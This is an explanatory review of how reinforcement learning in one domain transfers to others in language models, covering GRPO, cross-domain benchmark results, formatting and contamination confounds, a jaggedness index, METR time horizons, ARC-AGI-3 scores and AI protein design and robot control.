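The main experiments all use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model attempts each problem several times, often 8 or 16, and a program usually gives an attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt then gets an "advantage":

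(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are all the same, so the model learns nothing from that problem. GRPO therefore strengthens what the model already does some of the time.

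### Mathematics improves with almost any training

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 5,000 problems from one domain each. Their "logic" problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Their "puzzles" came from 36 other types. The table shows the change in each test score, in percentage points, from the first training step to the last:

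| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on knights and knaves logic puzzles raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did. Mathematics training raised the logic score by only 9 points, compared with 77 for logic training. Small differences in the table mean little, because the mathematics score already varied from 36% to 42% between runs at the first step.

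Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar pattern in larger models. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (such as predicting what a program will output) and questions about tables. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. Mathematics, code and science scores improved with training in other domains. Logic, simulation and table scores hardly improved without training on problems from the same domain.

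Training in other domains improved performance on easier mathematics and coding tests much more than on hard ones, such as the AIME, a competition for strong school students.

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents programs that generate endless new problems of more than 100 types. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on games, its algebra score rose from 23.8% to 45.6%, but its score on ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles, fell from 6.5% to 4.3%.

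The model's 22-point gain in algebra after training on games probably came from learning something less specific than skill at games, such as working carefully through a problem before answering. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the same model on some games and tested it on another, and its score rose only from 0% to 3.3%. Skill at games that barely helps with a new game is unlikely to have caused such a large gain in algebra.

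### Does mathematics help with code, law and medicine?

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive" fields such as law, medicine and finance. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.27 in the knowledge-intensive fields.

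The −0.27 is an average over models that differed in many ways besides their training domain. Across all 18 models, including some trained for finance or conversation, the change outside the training domain ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24.

In a controlled experiment, Hu, Zhu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive fields. The mathematics copy improved at mathematics and code but got worse at the knowledge-intensive tests. The code copy also got worse at those tests. The knowledge copy improved at mathematics but got worse in its own domain. The researchers attributed this decline to how little law, medicine and finance have in common.

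None of the three copies improved significantly in the two domains it was not trained on, taken together. When the researchers repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere. The 1.4-point gain was statistically significant, so the lack of transfer may depend partly on the model.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) found even less transfer in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on the mathematics problems from Guru, and repeated each run three times. The models improved on mathematics tests they had not trained on, but their code and science scores barely changed. Some larger models, especially those with 14 billion parameters, got worse at zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to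 work out, for example, each person's nationality and job.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Cheng, Hao and colleagues that code and science benefit from training elsewhere, although both groups used Qwen2.5 models and Guru problems. However, Tan and colleagues used over 50,000 mathematics problems instead of 3,000, and Hu, Zhu and colleagues found that the gap between gains inside and outside the training domain widens as training continues. Tan and colleagues also gave the models separate instructions for each type of test, which may have left less room for training to improve how the models presented their answers.

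Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found that mathematics training helped with puzzles and harmed coding. They started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and an "instruct" version, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. They trained each version on competition problems, a number game called Countdown, or both. In all six runs, the average puzzle score rose and the average coding score fell. The worst case was the base model trained on Countdown, whose coding average dropped from 67.5% to 29.6%.

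### The order of training

The effects of training can also depend on which domain comes first. Yang and colleagues trained models on two domains in succession and compared them with models trained on only one. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science, about the same as or slightly better than the single-domain models. A model trained in the reverse order scored 78% in mathematics and 25% in science, having lost much of what it gained from the science training.

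With three domains, training in the order logic, mathematics, science gave an average of 70%, and the reverse order gave 56%. A single number can't describe how much mathematics helps science, because the effect depends on what the model learned before and what it learns next.

The next table shows the main results of training in one domain. A plus sign means scores rose, a minus sign means they fell, and a zero means they hardly changed.

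| Trained on | Tested on | Sign | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Code | + | Hu, Zhu and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Code | − | Li, Pan and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Code and science | 0 | Tan and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Science | + | Yang and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Law, medicine, finance | − | Hu, Zhu and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Logic puzzles | + | Li, Pan and colleagues |
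| Mathematics | Logic puzzles | − in some larger models | Tan and colleagues |
| Code | Mathematics | − for base model, mixed for instruct | Li, Pan and colleagues |
| Code | Law, medicine, finance | − | Hu, Zhu and colleagues |
| Knowledge-intensive fields | Mathematics | + | Hu, Zhu and colleagues |
| Science | Mathematics | + | Yang and colleagues |
| Logic puzzles | Mathematics | + | Yang and colleagues |
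| Games | Algebra | + | Stojanovski and colleagues |
| Games | Abstract grid puzzles | − | Stojanovski and colleagues |
| Each Guru domain | Mathematics, code, science | + | Cheng, Hao and colleagues |
| Each Guru domain | Other domains among logic, simulation, tables | 0 | Cheng, Hao and colleagues |

Hu, Zhu and colleagues explain their results by similarity, arguing that mathematics and code both require exact logical steps, while law and medicine require looser judgement. This is close to Thorndike and Woodworth's idea of identical elements. Similarity explains why mathematics can help with code but, as with span and updating training in people, it can't easily explain transfer in only one direction. Training on knowledge-intensive questions improved mathematics, but mathematics training did not improve performance on those questions.

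### Better answers or better formatting?

A program marks most of these tests, so a model gets no credit for a correct answer that the program can't find. Base models often lose credit this way because nobody has trained them to answer in a fixed format. If training in any domain teaches a model to put its final answer in the expected place, its scores will rise in other domains too.

Yang and colleagues' science results look like an example. Their science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. The model first scored around 10%, which suggests that it often gave no answer the scoring program could read. Mathematics training raised its score to 19.6% and logic training to 21.5%. Both are listed as gains in the table, but they are still below 25%, so they aren't evidence that the model learned any science.

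Formatting can also make a model seem to have lost ability. Li, Pan and colleagues trained the base model on competition mathematics and tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, two coding tests that ask for short programs. Its HumanEval score rose from 70% to 82%, while its MBPP score fell from 65% to 39%. Damage to its coding ability should have lowered both scores.

They also showed how much the score depends on the template, the fixed text around each question with instructions on how to respond. After they trained the base model on knights and knaves, it scored 3%, 52% and 64% on MBPP with three different templates. It had scored 65% before the training, so the apparent loss of coding ability ranged from almost none to almost total.

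Cheng, Hao and colleagues took precautions against this problem. They continued each training run until scores stopped improving, used the same general instructions throughout, and checked that a 32-billion-parameter model, which follows instructions better, showed the same pattern. Their results are therefore better evidence that something besides formatting carried over.

### The same training in different models

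Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, reported broad benefits from mathematics. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, and it improved on every test of coding, science, planning and conversation that they tried. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, later trained the same base model on problems from the same collection, and also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B on them. The table gives scores before and after training:

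| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

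The two groups measured different gains in planning from mathematics training, 55 points in one laboratory and 12 in the other. The trained Qwen model scored about 65% or 66% in both, but the untrained model scored 11% in one and 54% in the other. Most of the difference comes from how well each group drew out the untrained model's ability, and the gains reported in the other studies could depend on this too.

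Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the fourteen tests outside mathematics, though some of the changes were tiny. Cheng, Huang and colleagues conclude that success in the training domain does not reliably predict how performance will change in other domains. I would be cautious about attributing the difference to the model family, because the Gemma model had already been trained to follow instructions and the Qwen model had not. Gemma also gained only two points on MATH500, so there was little improvement to carry over.

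The training method also matters. Huan and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen by supervised fine-tuning, teaching it to imitate worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. Its MATH500 score rose to 85.0%, nearly as high as with reinforcement learning, but its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%.

Training a model on its own solutions may harm its other skills less than training it on another model's. In *ROSS* (2026), researchers retrained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on solutions it had generated itself. The paper reports that retraining on mathematics improved every coding and instruction-following score they measured, and that ordinary supervised training on successful solutions improved those scores even more. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports a related result for distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher". Training on mathematics carried over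 to code and science more fully when the two models had the same origin.

### Bringing out what is already there

Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that training often brings out knowledge a model already has. Qwen models were pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning in almost any domain can help them use that knowledge. Their pretraining probably included far fewer logic, simulation and table problems, so they had to learn those skills by training on such problems directly.

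The strongest evidence that training brings out ability a model already has comes from experiments that Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite. In these, Qwen models got much better at mathematics when researchers rewarded them at random, or even for wrong answers. A model can't learn mathematics from random rewards, so the ability must already have been there. Such rewards help other families of models much less. Since nearly all the experiments in this section used Qwen models, their results may make mathematics look easier to improve than it generally is.

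Another way to look for hidden ability is to give the untrained model more attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. On AIME problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of Guru had a higher pass@k than its base model when k was small, but the base model caught up at k = 64. This suggests that training made correct solutions more frequent without making new ones possible. On zebra puzzles, the trained model stayed ahead, which fits the idea that it had learned something new. But Guru includes zebra puzzles, so this result doesn't show transfer to an untrained domain.

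Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical model of how existing abilities can produce both gains and losses. They assume that a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and that reinforcement learning changes how often it picks each one. In an idealised limit, training removes the strategies it supports less and keeps the others in their original proportions. The new chance of choosing a strategy that works on some other task is

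P(supported by training and works on the task) / P(supported by training)

where both probabilities come from the model before training.

Suppose a model facing a logic puzzle chooses strategy A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Mathematics training supports only B and C, so the model stops using A. If only C solves the puzzle, the success rate rises from 10% to 10/40, or 25%. If only A solves it, the success rate falls from 60% to zero. The model has learned no new strategy in either case. This could explain why the same training helps on some tasks and hurts on others, but the theory describes a much simpler system than a real language model.

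The theory also shows why Pass@k can't prove that a skill is new. On a puzzle called BoxNet, mathematics training raised the share of problems that Qwen solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%, but the model may already have been able to solve the additional problems on rare attempts. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem at each attempt has about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. If training made the right strategy ten times more common, that would rise to about 64%.

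Cheng, Huang and colleagues also compared the strategies in Qwen's answers before and after mathematics training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7, as the theory would predict. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may be new, but 16 answers are too few to tell, because a strategy that the base model uses once in 50 attempts has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16.

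The weakest part of this explanation is the claim about pretraining. Cheng, Hao and colleagues did not measure how much logic or mathematics Qwen had seen, and Yang and colleagues, who propose the same explanation, acknowledge that they did not separate it from alternatives such as overlapping knowledge. The domains that hardly improved also contain some of the hardest tests, and hard tests improved less even within mathematics. If we assume that pretraining covered a domain because its scores rise easily, we are arguing in a circle. Someone could test the idea by counting the relevant examples in a model's public pretraining data before running the experiment.

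Bringing out existing knowledge counts as transfer by the definition used so far, because training in one domain caused better performance in another. For a developer who wants a better coding model, it makes no difference whether mathematics training taught the model something new or only got it to use what it already knew.

If mathematics training taught the model a general skill, it should help in new domains, even with problems unlike anything in pretraining. If it brought out existing knowledge, it will help only where the model has relevant knowledge, and the gains will stop once the model uses that knowledge reliably. The evidence fits the second explanation better, at least for Qwen models and mathematics. To separate the two, researchers could train a third copy of the model with random rewards, or reward it only for correct formatting. This copy would serve the same purpose as an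 active control group in studies of brain training.

### Larger models and agents

Most of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and most of the tests require only a single answer. Companies increasingly want agents, which take many actions in a row and respond to what happens.

The clearest large gains come from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a 35-billion-parameter model trained to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. The researchers used reinforcement learning on only one environment, the command-line terminal, and tested the model on three others:

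| Environment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal (trained) | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Calling external tools | 53.5 | 58.5 |

The researchers attribute this to general knowledge of how environments behave, such as how errors spread from one step to the next. That may be right, but the gains in the other environments appeared within the first ten training steps. The starting model had no special training in predicting environments, so some of the early improvement may have come from learning what kind of prediction the task required. The experiment tested whether the model could predict the results of actions, not whether it could choose good ones.

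*Connect the Dots* (2026) trained an AI agent on sequences of tasks in a modified version of FrozenLake, a simple game. The agent improved in an alchemy game and a simulated terminal, neither of which it had trained on. The paper cautiously describes this as "a certain degree of cross-domain generalization".

Even with larger models, the direction of transfer can matter. *ROSS* reports that when its model was retrained on code instead of mathematics, its scores rose by 1.6 and 2.7 points on two mathematics competitions and fell by 1.8 points on a third. These competitions have few problems, so the changes could easily be due to chance.

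Developers can also improve a model in several domains more simply, by training it on all of them. Yang and colleagues mixed mathematics, science and logic problems in one training run, and the model scored 80% in mathematics, 40% in science and 95% in logic, compared with 83%, 38% and 88% for models trained only on the subject tested. The high logic score depended on including logic problems, since mathematics training alone had done little for logic. The mixed model's scores therefore do not by themselves show a single general ability.

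## How uneven are AI systems with high scores?

By July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Yet it scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that members of the public can work out in minutes. This puzzled OpenAI staff, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

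An AI system is jagged if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. People are uneven too, but a mathematician who couldn't learn a simple puzzle game would be very unusual. Correlations between benchmarks can't detect jaggedness, because even if every model were brilliant at mathematics and terrible at puzzle games, the two scores could still be perfectly correlated across models.

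### Measuring jaggedness against people

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure jaggedness. For each task, they convert the model's score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the human average:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They then limit the z-scores, for example by counting anything above 3 as 3 and anything below −3 as −3. Without a limit, one superhuman skill, such as multiplying huge numbers, could swamp everything else. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the limited z-scores:

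J = √(sum of (z − average z)² / number of tasks)

An index of zero means the model is equally far above or below people at every task, so a model that is equally bad at everything also gets zero.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind illustrate this with two Gemini models and two tests. On the AIME mathematics competition, people average 6.24 out of 15, with a standard deviation of 3.5. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people average 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8.

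| Model | AIME score | AIME z-score | ARC-AGI-1 score | ARC-AGI-1 z-score | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores. Gemini became less jagged because it gained about 1.5 standard deviations on the puzzles but only 0.3 in mathematics.

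It had little room to improve in mathematics. A perfect score has a z-score of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a model with full marks on both would have an index of 0.47. Models therefore look smoother on these two tests as they approach full marks, even if their underlying abilities are as uneven as before.

The indices also depend on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics average comes from students good enough to enter the AIME, while the puzzle average comes from a more ordinary group. If the mathematics average came from ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in that subject, which would raise their indices to about 2.0 and 1.3. Morris and colleagues chose the two tests only to show how the method works, not to measure Gemini's overall jaggedness.

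### The same index for memory experts

Maguire and colleagues published the recognition scores needed to calculate a jaggedness index for their ten memory experts, but did not calculate one themselves. The calculation below uses the controls as the human standard and the experts' average in place of the model's score.

| Material | Experts' average | Controls' average | Controls' standard deviation | z-score |
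|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit numbers | 25.9 | 18.5 | 3.06 | 2.42 |
| Faces | 27.6 | 25.7 | 3.27 | 0.58 |
| Snowflakes | 19.7 | 19.7 | 4.67 | 0 |

The average z-score is 1.00 and the index is about 1.03.

That number is above Gemini 3 Pro's and below Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but it can't be used to rank memory experts against the models by jaggedness. The tasks are different, and the standard deviations come from only ten controls. Averaging ten experts also hides some of each expert's unevenness. Above all, the researchers picked the three materials to produce gaps of different sizes. The index would be 1.21 without the faces and 0.29 without the numbers.

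SF's scores show how much the limit affects the index. His span of 80 digits was 57.6 standard deviations above average, while his consonant span was normal. With the limit, the first counts as 3 and the second as zero, so his index is 1.5, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Without the limit, it would be 28.8. The index can show whether one model is more jagged than another if both are measured on the same tasks, with the same human group and the same limit, but its size means little otherwise.

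### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares domains using human working time as the common unit. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself takes, which is usually much less.

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated AI models' time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. The best models of the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer by clicking and typing. A model that could do 100-minute programming tasks could therefore do only 1- to 2.5-minute tasks with a mouse and keyboard.

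These horizons were growing exponentially. With a doubling time of four months, a horizon becomes 40 times longer in about 21 months and 100 times longer in about 27, so METR put computer use about two years behind the other domains. Computer use was improving at a similar rate to those domains, so the ratio between their horizons was not shrinking. Self-driving was falling further behind, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

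The computer-use estimates were very rough. Only overall scores were available for most of the benchmarks, so METR had to assume how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer. A single weakness may also explain much of the gap. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined on that computer-use benchmark to inaccurate mouse clicks. A model that fails a task only because it clicks in the wrong place gets the same score as one that can't plan the task at all.

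These figures are now out of date, and METR can't simply update them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR still forecasts that horizons across all economically valuable work will "range over several orders of magnitude", with some hundreds or thousands of times longer than others. The 2025 study covered few kinds of work, and METR notes that it left out most of the skills needed in management and nursing.

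### Changing familiar questions

An AI system with a high score can also perform unevenly within a single domain. When Chase and Ericsson gave SF digits that he could not treat as running times, his span fell, though he soon adapted. Researchers can test AI models similarly by altering the kind of problem the models were trained on.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, sorted 44,785 problems by similarity of meaning. They used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen2.5 models on 2,000 closely related problems, then tested them on five sets of other problems, each less similar to the training problems than the last. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with the original models, in percentage points:

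| Model | Most similar | Second | Third | Fourth | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The steady decline is more convincing than the losses at the end, because each set had only 80 problems and a loss of 2.5 points is just two of them. The training clearly helped less as the problems became less familiar, but it may not have done any harm.

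In another experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced a rule of mathematics with a false one and told the model to use it. For example, they might tell the model to add before multiplying, so that 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. After reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics problems, the larger model solved 74.8% of ordinary problems but only 41.2% of the altered ones. In one example they examined, it used the usual order of operations instead of the new one.

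Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 5% unsolvable, far too few to explain a 34-point fall. But the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the model to ignore new rules, since the model may have done so before this training too. People also slip back into old habits when a familiar rule changes, and without human scores we can't say how unusual the model's mistakes are.

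Averages can hide this kind of weakness. Chen and colleagues divided a set of mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty and trained one copy of a model on each. The copies' average scores across all five levels ranged only from 78.6% to 80.1%, but on the hardest problems the best copy scored 9 points above the average of the others.

### Contamination

A model may also score well because its training data included the test questions or close copies of them. This is called contamination. SWE-bench Verified, for many months the standard test of AI programming, has 500 problems from real open-source projects. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the automatic tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

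Contamination makes scores too high and faulty tests make them too low, but the errors don't simply cancel out. If a test accepts only one of several correct solutions, a model that has seen the accepted one will pass, while a model that is better at programming may fail by submitting a different correct solution. Near the top of such a benchmark, a higher score could reflect more contamination.

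Keeping the questions secret only partly solves the problem. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, explains that a developer can have a model generate puzzles similar to the public ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful attempts. The secret puzzles would no longer be very new to a model trained on millions of these.

The foundation believes that this has happened, deliberately or not, with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. These puzzles are grids in which each number stands for a colour. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt gave only the numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI, but the model correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Its training data must have included a good deal of ARC-AGI material, although we can't tell from this how much the material raised its score.

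This affects the jaggedness example, because Gemini's index fell from 1.50 to 0.91 mainly through progress on ARC-AGI-1. The index would fall by the same amount whether Gemini had become better at visual reasoning in general or mainly at this kind of puzzle.

One way to avoid the problem is to test AI systems on material that developers have had less reason to train on. *Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces GauntletBench, which has 100 tasks in five professional applications, including a video editor, a 3D modeller and a circuit designer. The best AI agent completed 19.1% of the tasks, while people with no expertise in these applications completed more than 80%.

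This gap has at least two possible causes. The applications were less familiar than those in most benchmarks, and the tasks relied heavily on vision, including judging events over time and reasoning about three-dimensional objects. Agents might do just as badly at such tasks in a familiar application. To separate the causes, researchers could test visually simple tasks in the unfamiliar applications. The results also date from June 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, and weaknesses can disappear quickly.

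### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. ARC Prize scores models on 55 unpublished games, which it deliberately made different from its 25 public ones.

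The score depends on how many actions a model needs. For each completed level, it is roughly

(human actions / model's actions)²

where the human number comes from a typical person among those who finished the level. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for that level. ARC Prize stops a model that uses five times as many, so even a model that barely finished every level in time would score about 4%. The four leading models tested in March 2026 scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, which means they completed very little.

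ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game, and kept the game if at least two of them completed it. The often-repeated statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that every game is possible for some people without training, but a typical person would not complete them all.

ARC Prize now reports two scores for many models. In its standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one turn to the next. In the "provider adapter" setup, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and software condenses long histories.

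| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize reports the September scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the July scores and the November scores with the provider adapter in *Results*. Zvi Mowshowitz reports the November scores on the standard setup in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

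Part of the apparent weakness came from the test setup. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by letting it keep its reasoning and condense its history. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used one standard setup to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, since someone who wants to use GPT-6 Astra needs to know what it can do with its normal memory, while the standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies. The choice of setup can't explain the rise from under 1% to 70% or more within the standard column.

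### General ability or training for the games?

There is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can learn games it has never seen. It could not have memorised solutions to the secret games unless they had leaked. With the provider adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it did not succeed by trying everything.

GPT-6 Astra also played the games differently from earlier models. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that those two models sometimes mistook a new game for one they knew from training. The mathematics model that kept using the ordinary order of operations made a similar mistake. By September, GPT-6 Astra was working out each game's rules and recording them in a shorthand it invented as it played.

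But OpenAI could have produced this ability by training the model on thousands of similar games. Keeping the test games secret does not rule this out, and outsiders can't see the training data. The games have clear winning conditions, so they suit reinforcement learning well. METR likewise says that benchmarks in general are easy to improve on by training because they are usually cheap to run and score.

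A system can do well on ARC-AGI-3 because people designed it for that purpose. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the research group Tufa Labs won a contest for such systems with a score of 72.56%. According to ARC Prize, the group's earlier entry, which won a prize for the best result by the end of June, was a small open model that played by writing and running Python code. The contest used a different set of secret games, so we can't rank the winning score against GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. But the result does show that a system can score about 70% without a leading general-purpose model.

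The benefit of preparing for particular games can also be very narrow. Before the launch, researchers built software to help models play three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the rest. The software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the score was 0% with or without it.

Comparisons between models also suggest that general ability is only part of the explanation. On ARC-AGI-2, the older test with fixed puzzles, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. If the same ability determined both scores, two models so close on one test should not be nearly 70 points apart on the other. The cause could be training on interactive tasks or similar games, or a difference in setup, but we can't tell which from the scores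 alone.

Growing generality and targeted training may both contribute to high scores. Training a model on many kinds of game could make it good at learning new games without making it good at everything else. ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) is also impressed but argues that the key question is how robust the new ability is.

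Epoch AI had models older than GPT-6.2 Astra, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, play a card game called Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times. The models had the rulebook and could take notes, and Epoch AI encouraged them to learn from their mistakes. They improved very little with practice and stayed far below an expert person's score of 20 out of 21. If GPT-6.2 Astra learned this game by playing it, without having trained on anything similar, that would be much better evidence of a general ability to learn than another perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

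## How does AI expertise differ from skill gained through human practice?

SF had about an hour a day for practice, so practicing digits left him less time for consonants. AI developers also have limited budgets, but they can train one model on mathematics, law, code and biology in the same run. Every copy of the model then has all of these skills.

A memory expert may be good at only a few things because people only have time to practise a few. That limit hardly applies to a general-purpose model.

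### AlphaGo, proteins and robots

The AI system most like a memory expert is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. It trained only on Go, first on human games and then by playing against itself. AlphaGo was even more specialised than SF, who could at least attempt to recall consonants. It could not have taken a digit span test, because it could only take in the position of the stones and produce a move.

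General-purpose models are very different. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes models that design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and designers often want theirs to attach to a particular target in the body.

*OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the main laboratory test. GPT-6.2 designed shapes for small proteins to fit five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acids and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 attached to their targets.

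The next table compares OpenAI's models with systems built for protein work. Some figures come from a Japanese report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

| Task | OpenAI's models | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a required part (computer test) | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a required overall shape (computer test) | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
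| Predicting how a small molecule fits a protein (computer test) | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Making small proteins that attach to a target (laboratory test) | 10.9% | 19% (RFdiffusion) |

An unreleased OpenAI research model achieved the 43.7%, and GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion on that task. The 19% comes from RFdiffusion's original paper, so the two laboratory figures come from different experiments and may not be comparable. OpenAI's models are also weak at predicting a protein's full structure from its amino acids, so their skill varies even within protein work.

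Language models can now control robots too. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two hands and a camera in its head. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times, then made ten scored attempts at each in new rooms, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts. It never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a moving cart. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in an index of robot control, ahead of every system designed only for robots.

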